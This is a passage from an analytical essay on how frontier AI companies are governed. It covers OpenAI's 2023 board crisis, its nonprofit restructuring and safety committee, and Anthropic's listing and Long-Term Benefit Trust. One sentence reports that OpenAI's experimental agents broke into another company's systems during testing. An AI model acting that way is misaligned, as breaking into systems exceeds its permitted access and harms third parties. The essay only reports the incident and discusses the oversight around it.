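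The case can also be read as showing that the guardians had too little power. They could announce a withdrawal, but they couldn't stop Unilever from handing the business to Zinger. If they could have stopped it, they would have hurt investors and achieved their aim. They did win the almond contract, which benefits Palestinian farmers, so they didn't fail completely. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their authority, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

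An AI company's guardians would face much higher stakes, which changes how many mistakes are tolerable. At the imaginary company, an early release would earn the owners $10 billion but impose an expected loss of $50 billion on society. Suppose its guardians halt some releases that dangerous and, by mistake, some harmless ones, and each halt costs $10 billion. They would do more good than harm as long as more than one in five of the halted releases was dangerous (0.2 × 50 = 10). Investors who look at the false alarms would consider the board reckless, even though society would be better off with it.

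That calculation assumes the halt lasts. If investors or staff reverse it and drive out the cautious directors, the company may end up less safe than if the guardians had kept quiet. This is Fried and Reiter's most persuasive point, because many people would stand to gain a great deal of money by reversing a halt at an AI company.

### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, makes the more familiar complaint that guardians will do too little, but blames people other than ordinary shareholders. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how a listed company may gradually abandon its social commitments. For example, a bidder may be able to pay more for a clean company because it plans to let the factories pollute. Many shareholders dislike pollution, but each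 has too few votes to affect the outcome, so none feels responsible for it and they all sell. The board knows this, so it lets the factories pollute first to keep the bidder away.

A foundation or trust with enough votes can block that bidder. But the chapter argues that AI companies are still exposed to "superstakeholders", the essential employees and suppliers who also own part of the company. When a dissatisfied shareholder sells, the company keeps the same staff and computers. But researchers can leave for a rival, and a cloud computing provider can withhold the machines that run the company's models.

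Paying employees in shares also changes what they want. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer caution, since they could lose their jobs in a disaster but would not be paid more after a success. Employees with shares gain when the company's value rises, and a board that shelves an important product puts those gains at risk. Start-ups offer shares because they rarely have enough cash to compete for scarce researchers. When OpenAI's employees sold some of their shares in early 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a $1 million stake had grown to about $2.8 million.

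The chapter presents its explanation of what moved OpenAI's staff in 2023 as speculation, and they may simply have trusted their chief executive more than the board. Owning shares also doesn't always keep people quiet. Many of the more than 1,200 AI workers who asked the American government in July 2026 to prepare for a possible slowdown were at companies that pay partly in shares. But they have much less to lose from signing a letter than from a halted product, so the letter doesn't show how they would respond to a halt.

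The chapter suggests tying employees' share awards to safety goals, but this has the same weakness as executives' bonuses if the danger appears long after the shares vest. Another idea is to borrow at low interest from investors who care about the mission, on terms that turn the debt into shares if the company abandons the mission for profit. The new shares would shrink everybody else's stake, including the employees'. But AI companies need so much money that it would be hard to find enough lenders who will accept a poor return.

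### An investor who can stop paying

Investors usually fund start-ups in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to satisfy them before it gets more. If an existing investor refuses to invest again, others may take that as a bad sign and stay away. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that this lets investors influence even a board on which they have no votes. Large technology companies that supply computing power have similar leverage, as does a star founder who threatens to leave.

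Weiss shows why even a completely sincere guardian might give way. A start-up might be controlled by someone who wants only what is best for society. A safety feature would make its product worth 10 units more to society but less profitable. The investor the company depends on threatens to stop funding it unless it releases the product immediately. Closing the company would be worth zero to society.

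| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

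The guardian never releases a product that does more harm than good. But when even the less safe version is better than no product, the guardian gives in and the investor gets the early release. A guardian who refused every compromise would resist, but society would then lose the product altogether. Weiss concludes that anyone judging an AI company's structure should ask whom the company most depends on to survive, as well as who has the votes.

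The example makes the investor look stronger than many investors are. Closing the company would destroy the investor's own stake, so the threat may be a bluff, and a guardian who gives in once can expect the investor to repeat it. A company with several investors, or enough cash for two years, can refuse one of them. Separately, Weiss doubts guardians' judgment, a problem that more money would not solve. Guardians may have fewer conflicts of interest than the people who built the product, but they usually know less about it, so they may misjudge which version is safe.

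Danish foundation-owned companies rarely face such a threat. They tend to have little debt and steady earnings, so they can pay for much of their investment themselves. Several of the studies that Thomsen reviews found that they grew more slowly than other companies. A frontier AI company whose guardians wanted the same independence would have to build up its own cash before developing its next expensive model, and accept that rivals with more outside money might finish theirs first.

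## What did nonprofit control achieve at OpenAI?

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. No investor had the votes to stop it, yet Altman returned five days later and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A Danish foundation whose company funds itself might have waited out the protests, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and on researchers whom any rival would have hired. The nonprofit still controls the company, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it, and its safety committee has formally asked for two models to be delayed.

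### From donations to capped profits

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, its stated goal was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018.

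Donations could not pay for the computing that larger models needed. In 2019 the board moved OpenAI's staff into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors controlled. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion. OpenAI warned every investor that its mission took precedence over profit and that they would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

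Investors could still make a profit, but only up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

The cap could also make a gamble less attractive. Suppose this investor's stake will earn $1 billion if the company is careful, while a reckless strategy has an even chance of earning $4 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $2 billion on average, so the investor would want to take it. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, and caution is the better choice. But if being careful would earn $200 million and the gamble has an even chance of earning $800 million or nothing, the cap makes no difference and the gamble is still worth twice as much. A cap this high restrains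 only investors who are already close to multiplying their money a hundredfold. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, which would have affected them sooner.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members at the time. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They were a majority, so they needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

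The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

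By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell some of their shares, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors lobbied for Altman's return. Some considered suing, but they had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their profits.

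The directors could have refused to give in. The nonprofit would then have kept complete control of a company with hardly any staff, while Altman led many of the same researchers at Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Toner had reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the work had ended with the company, but after Microsoft's offer, the work would probably have continued under ordinary shareholders. This threat was worse for the directors than the one in Weiss's example, where the dangerous product at least disappears if the company closes.

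Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easy, and some of them may not have wanted to work for Microsoft. But the directors would have had to risk almost the whole company to find out. Late on Tuesday they agreed to let Altman return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

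### Overpowered, or mistaken?

The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift treats the episode as a case of guardians losing to essential staff and suppliers. The board backed down quickly, which supports this reading.

Fried and Reiter put more of the blame on the directors. They argue that the board endangered the investors and defeated its own purpose, since most of its members lost their seats and some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. But the evidence for lasting harm is weak. Investors who kept their shares did extremely well, and the company's valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build safe AI, and it is hard to say whether that left the public better or worse off.

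Both readings are based on the assumption that the directors were defending the mission against profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because part-time directors cannot judge whether a model is ready for release if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

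The review also found that the old board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The board had no permanent replacement ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A shareholder-elected board would probably have consulted its largest investor first. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret because they feared that Altman would organise resistance, which is what happened once they announced it.

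On this evidence, the directors had a serious reason to act and handled it badly. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some staff to wait, or at least made them more reluctant to sign the letter. The dismissal might still have failed, since any new chief executive would have needed Microsoft's computers and the goodwill of employees who were expecting a large payment. The episode shows that the board's legal power was real but could not hold the company together. It gives little evidence of what would happen if the directors halted a dangerous model and explained why.

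### How the nonprofit kept control in 2025

OpenAI next tried to remove the business from the nonprofit's control entirely. It needed far more capital, and investors disliked both the caps and the unusual board. But a charity cannot simply give away what it owns, and attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

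Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, nearly ten times the $13.8 billion it had invested in total (Fortune, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. OpenAI could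 now look for computing power elsewhere, which should weaken one of the threats its board faced in 2023.

The conversion abolished the caps, and everybody now holds ordinary shares that rise and fall together. In exchange, the Foundation got its stake and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and gave up much of their value. The loss is greatest if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, because the old terms sent everything above the caps to the nonprofit. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the Foundation may do better with a quarter of the shares than with rights that pay out after everybody else has reached a cap.

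The Foundation's stake also gives it a reason to dislike delays in releasing models. In September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by advocates who had opposed the restructuring. If holding back a model lowered the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper. In March the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Its directors could sincerely worry that caution about AI would leave less money for curing diseases.

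### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation's 26% stake would not normally be enough to control the company, but its special shares, called Class N, give it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them, though the agreement with California does not describe that power as the Foundation's alone. Fortune reported that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", but that figure refers to the equity it gave up, not to votes.

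The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the conditions, and Delaware obtained similar ones. The conditions vary widely in how firmly they bind OpenAI.

| Commitment | What gives it force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Class N shares | The Foundation's board can choose to give up the shares |
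| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The company's charter | OpenAI has not published how it defines these issues |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation board's resolution and a contract with the company | California gets notice of major changes to the committee's authority, but no stated veto |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission | The agreement with California | It gives the state time to object, but no stated veto |
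| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | The agreement with California | The company largely decides what to include |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | The agreement with California | No standard for how much is enough |

A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had given 21 days' notice or appointed a director without the Foundation, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the company had done enough for teenagers. The company must also follow the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which promises to stop competing with a careful rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. It is hard to imagine a judge deciding when a rival had come close enough.

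The mission-only rule is the most important change from an ordinary PBC. The board of the imaginary AI company could refuse to fund its testing programme because testing would cost shareholders more than it saved them, but OpenAI's directors may not refuse on that ground. However, a board that wants to release a model can usually find another reason for the same bad decision. OpenAI's directors could argue that the delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, or that the money would do more for humanity if they spent it on research.

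The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it. The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

Any dispute about the agreement goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This gives OpenAI's mission a public enforcer, which the PBC statute does not provide. But the agreement sets no penalty for breaking its terms, and members of the public cannot enforce it themselves, so enforcement depends on an elected official being willing to sue.

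Most of the directors also sit on both boards, so as Foundation directors they are supposed to supervise what they approved as company directors. Until September 2026 Kolter was the only exception. That month, weeks before a deadline set in the agreement, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government, to its board and the safety committee. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics of the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The critics also point to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which they say Altman and D'Angelo own shares.

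### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. The case went to trial in 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports that a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman each suggested in testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

On 18 May a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours of deliberation. It found only that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

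The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI followed its mission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also didn't need to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties. Filing deadlines make it especially hard to stop a nonprofit from changing gradually, because a critic may have little harm to point to after the first small step, and the deadline may have passed by the time the pattern is obvious.

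### Has the safety committee used its power?

The trial produced the best evidence that the safety committee has an effect. Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed a release on other occasions. He recalled no resistance from the company.

The board tried to impose the nonprofit's values on the business in 2023 and failed, but the committee's requests seem to have worked. This answers a complaint from a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when OpenAI converted in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's published testimony doesn't show which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The company may not have resisted because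 it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't clearly show whether nonprofit control made a difference. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain works for the company rather than the Foundation, and the company's own safety staff could have stopped the release without the committee.

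The committee also has few resources, as far as outsiders can tell. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grant-making organisation. In July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into another company's systems during testing, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, but it can use that authority only if somebody tells it what is happening.

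California Attorney General Bonta responded to the break-in with a lawsuit in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state is suing the Foundation as well as the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply even to businesses without a mission. These laws let Bonta seek penalties, which the 2025 agreement does not provide. He also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators, despite promising his office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

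### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public on 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company had "not decided on timing yet" because some things would be easier while it was private. In September it ruled out listing that year and said safety was its priority, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

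A listing should not by itself end the Foundation's control. With limited exceptions, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. The greatest legal risk is that the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company, will agree to weaken these protections, though it would have to warn California first.

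A stock market listing could make OpenAI's staff either more or less likely to oppose a future halt. In 2023 employees were waiting for a rare chance to sell their shares, and the board's decision to fire Sam Altman threatened to take it away. Employees of a listed company can sell more often, so those who had already sold would have less to lose from a halt. Those who still held shares would see the price fall within minutes of the news.

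OpenAI will also need investors' money before it goes public. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If the safety committee halted an important model during those negotiations, the investors could ask for an even lower price.

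## What protects Anthropic's mission now that it is a listed company?

Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but buyers cannot replace most of its directors or make it release a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control almost every other vote. The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees back them. These rules protect Anthropic well against impatient shareholders, but much less well against its staff and suppliers, who can put pressure on the company without winning a vote.

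### A record sale of shares without control

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic priced them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. According to CBS News, the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. At $83 a share, that is about 980 million shares, or between 5% and 6% of the company. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on sale for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

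Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Investors paid this much even though Anthropic had just reported a bad quarter. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). So neither a quarterly loss nor the lack of control deterred them. This is weaker evidence that they would accept a long delay to an important model, since they may have paid so much because they expect rapid growth.

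Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the American public, warned investors that profit would not always come first. The company's directors must weigh profit against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports a warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. That comes close to admitting Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

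Companies list risks in S-1 filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are a poor guide to what the directors would give up for the mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

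### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A is for sale to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, kept the structure the company had set out a week earlier.

| Class | Main holders | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
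| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If every Class A shareholder voted for a proposal and the founders voted their special share against it, the proposal would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Selling more Class A shares wouldn't change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed. Anthropic told investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

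The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg estimates that each founder has about 240 million of these, which together make up between 9% and 10% of the company. They bring the founders' share of the general vote to roughly 55%, and probably more because Class N shares don't vote.

Public shareholders could still decide a vote if a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to use the Class F share. Its votes would then generally be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would also count for it, and it would pass.

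*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new ones were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. In September the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares, the kind start-ups usually sell to investors, had elected one director. The founders now have a majority of the votes for every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

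The founders can keep their votes while giving up most of their money. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the offer price, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so a 5% fall would cost that founder $1 billion on paper, or $200 million once the gifts were complete. A founder with less to lose from a falling share price may find it easier to delay a dangerous model. But that founder would also lose less from a reckless decision, which is one reason investors dislike permanent dual-class shares. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also keeps the votes on some shares that charities own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charities had irrevocably given him their votes.

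### What the trustees can do

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make its directors answer to somebody other than investors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By October 2026 it was entitled to fill four of seven seats.

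Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, but one seat was empty when the company filed to go public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the trust to keep trustees free of any financial interest in it, so they shouldn't get richer when a model launches early. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trustee who wanted to be reappointed would have to stay on good terms with the others.

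The trustees can give advice, and they can choose and remove directors. Under the registration statement, they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To block a decision on those matters, they need directors who are willing to vote against it. News reports sometimes overstate the trust's power. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions.

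The trustees also need to hear about a decision in time to act. Under the rules in force just before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene. For an ordinary product launch, they would probably depend on what directors and managers chose to tell them.

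The trust can also lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As loops points out, the chief executive could break a tie. So the trust did not control the board for several months before the listing, although it had the right to.

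### Who can overrule the trust

From the start, Anthropic included a failsafe that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It explained this in 2023 but didn't publish how large the majority had to be. Critics replied that nobody could judge the trust without that number, since a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach it. One sceptical post was titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026, but Anthropic filed it with its registration statement later that month.

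The power to overrule the trust now belongs mainly to insiders. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can do so if they have the employees' support. Employees vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as a vote on specified protections.

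This deals with much of the critics' original worry. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting Class N shares. Public investors can't outvote the founders, and the founders can't remove the trust's powers without their staff's support.

But employees may be a weak check on founders, because halting a product would hurt both groups. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023 but still got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, the staff could help the founders overrule the trustees legally, without anyone resigning. Even a rule requiring 85% of employees to agree might not prevent this, since about 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

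Anthropic's employees might behave differently. Many joined because of the company's reputation for safety, and trustees who explained a halt well could win them over. Fried and Reiter would in any case see a benefit in the override, since trustees can be wrong and somebody should be able to correct them. But it matters who holds that power. Employees know far more about the models than outside shareholders do, but they have just as much money at stake in the share price.

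Employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E shares. The rule stops a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's future. It also stops researchers from voting to protect the trust if they leave for another developer because they think Anthropic has become careless. The shares have no financial value, so losing them wouldn't stop anyone from leaving.

### If investors object to a delay

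Nobody has yet tested these powers in a public dispute, though the rules show how some disputes would probably go. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, discusses the whole arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance.

Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for three months to finish testing it, and the shares fall by 15%. Angry investors can propose a resolution, but it would fail. They can't elect a director, so an activist fund can't threaten to do so either. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. A lawsuit would almost certainly fail too, because the law gives a PBC's board so much freedom.

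The company could also afford the delay. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. A delay that cut revenue by a tenth for three months would cost it $1.7 billion. A guardian in Weiss's model gives way because the company will run out of money without the investor, and Anthropic is far from that position. But it has promised to spend several times its cash on computing, so it can't ignore its revenue for long.

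Anthropic's suppliers have more influence than its shareholders. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract. A release delay that hurt sales could therefore also hold up Google's money, and outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing the targets. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it is 13% on debt issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On the full amount, the difference would be almost $1.7 billion a year. A delayed release wouldn't necessarily breach a contract, but contracts like these give the finance department good reasons to prefer a launch on schedule.

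Business customers can also apply pressure by moving to a rival whose newest model is available. Voting rights can't prevent this, and the same would be true if Anthropic had never listed.

The share price would matter most to the people making the decision. On 27 November, eight days after trading began, the finance chief, Krishna Rao, used options to buy 830,000 shares for about $1.1 million and sold the same number for about $75 million. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), the sale notice, shows that he still held about 2 million shares or rights to shares, and options on another 11.1 million. If the price fell by 15% from $90, he would lose about $177 million on paper. The sale was not improper, and it reduced his exposure. But a finance chief with that much at stake will notice how a delay affects the share price, even if no shareholder can vote against him.

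Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that ordinary companies face all of this and can also face a shareholder revolt. Anthropic's structure removes the threat that investors will dismiss the chief executive, which matters because a chief executive who fears for their job may give in before any vote.

### If the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't order him to stop, but they can urge the directors they elected to vote for a halt, which would need four of the board's seven votes. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove and replace them, and the founders' special share would have no vote on it. If the board decided on a halt and Amodei ignored it, the board could dismiss him.

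The company could release the model before these steps are complete. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release itself. Anthropic's trustees would do better to act earlier, by choosing directors who share their view of acceptable risk and asking them what they would do in such a case.

The founders could fight back by asking employees to join them in overruling the trust, or by threatening to leave. Anthropic depends on its founders and leading researchers much as OpenAI depended on Altman, and rivals or investors would rush to fund them if they left. The trustees would have a better chance of prevailing than OpenAI's directors did in 2023 if they had prepared a replacement, warned the largest partners and published their evidence. Even then, they would be asking several thousand employees to trust four or five outsiders over the founders they had chosen to work for.

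The structure does not automatically favour caution, because the trust could also be the side that wants to move faster. Its purpose is to benefit humanity, and its members might conclude that people urgently need a new medical model while the founders want another three months of tests. The trust's directors could then outvote the founders and order the release.

### When the founders leave

The founders' special share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days, so four of the seven could leave without ending the arrangement. The remaining founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If only three were left, two people could control most decisions put to shareholders at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

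Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decide general votes alone. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. That would slow any investor trying to replace the shareholders' directors.

The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would go on electing a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic from then on. Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, this arrangement would not hand control to the stock market. Investors also couldn't end Anthropic's public-benefit status on their own, because the board has to propose that change. The arrangement would closely resemble a Danish industrial foundation's control of its company, except that Anthropic's trust has no dividends to spend and no government agency checking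 that it follows its charter.

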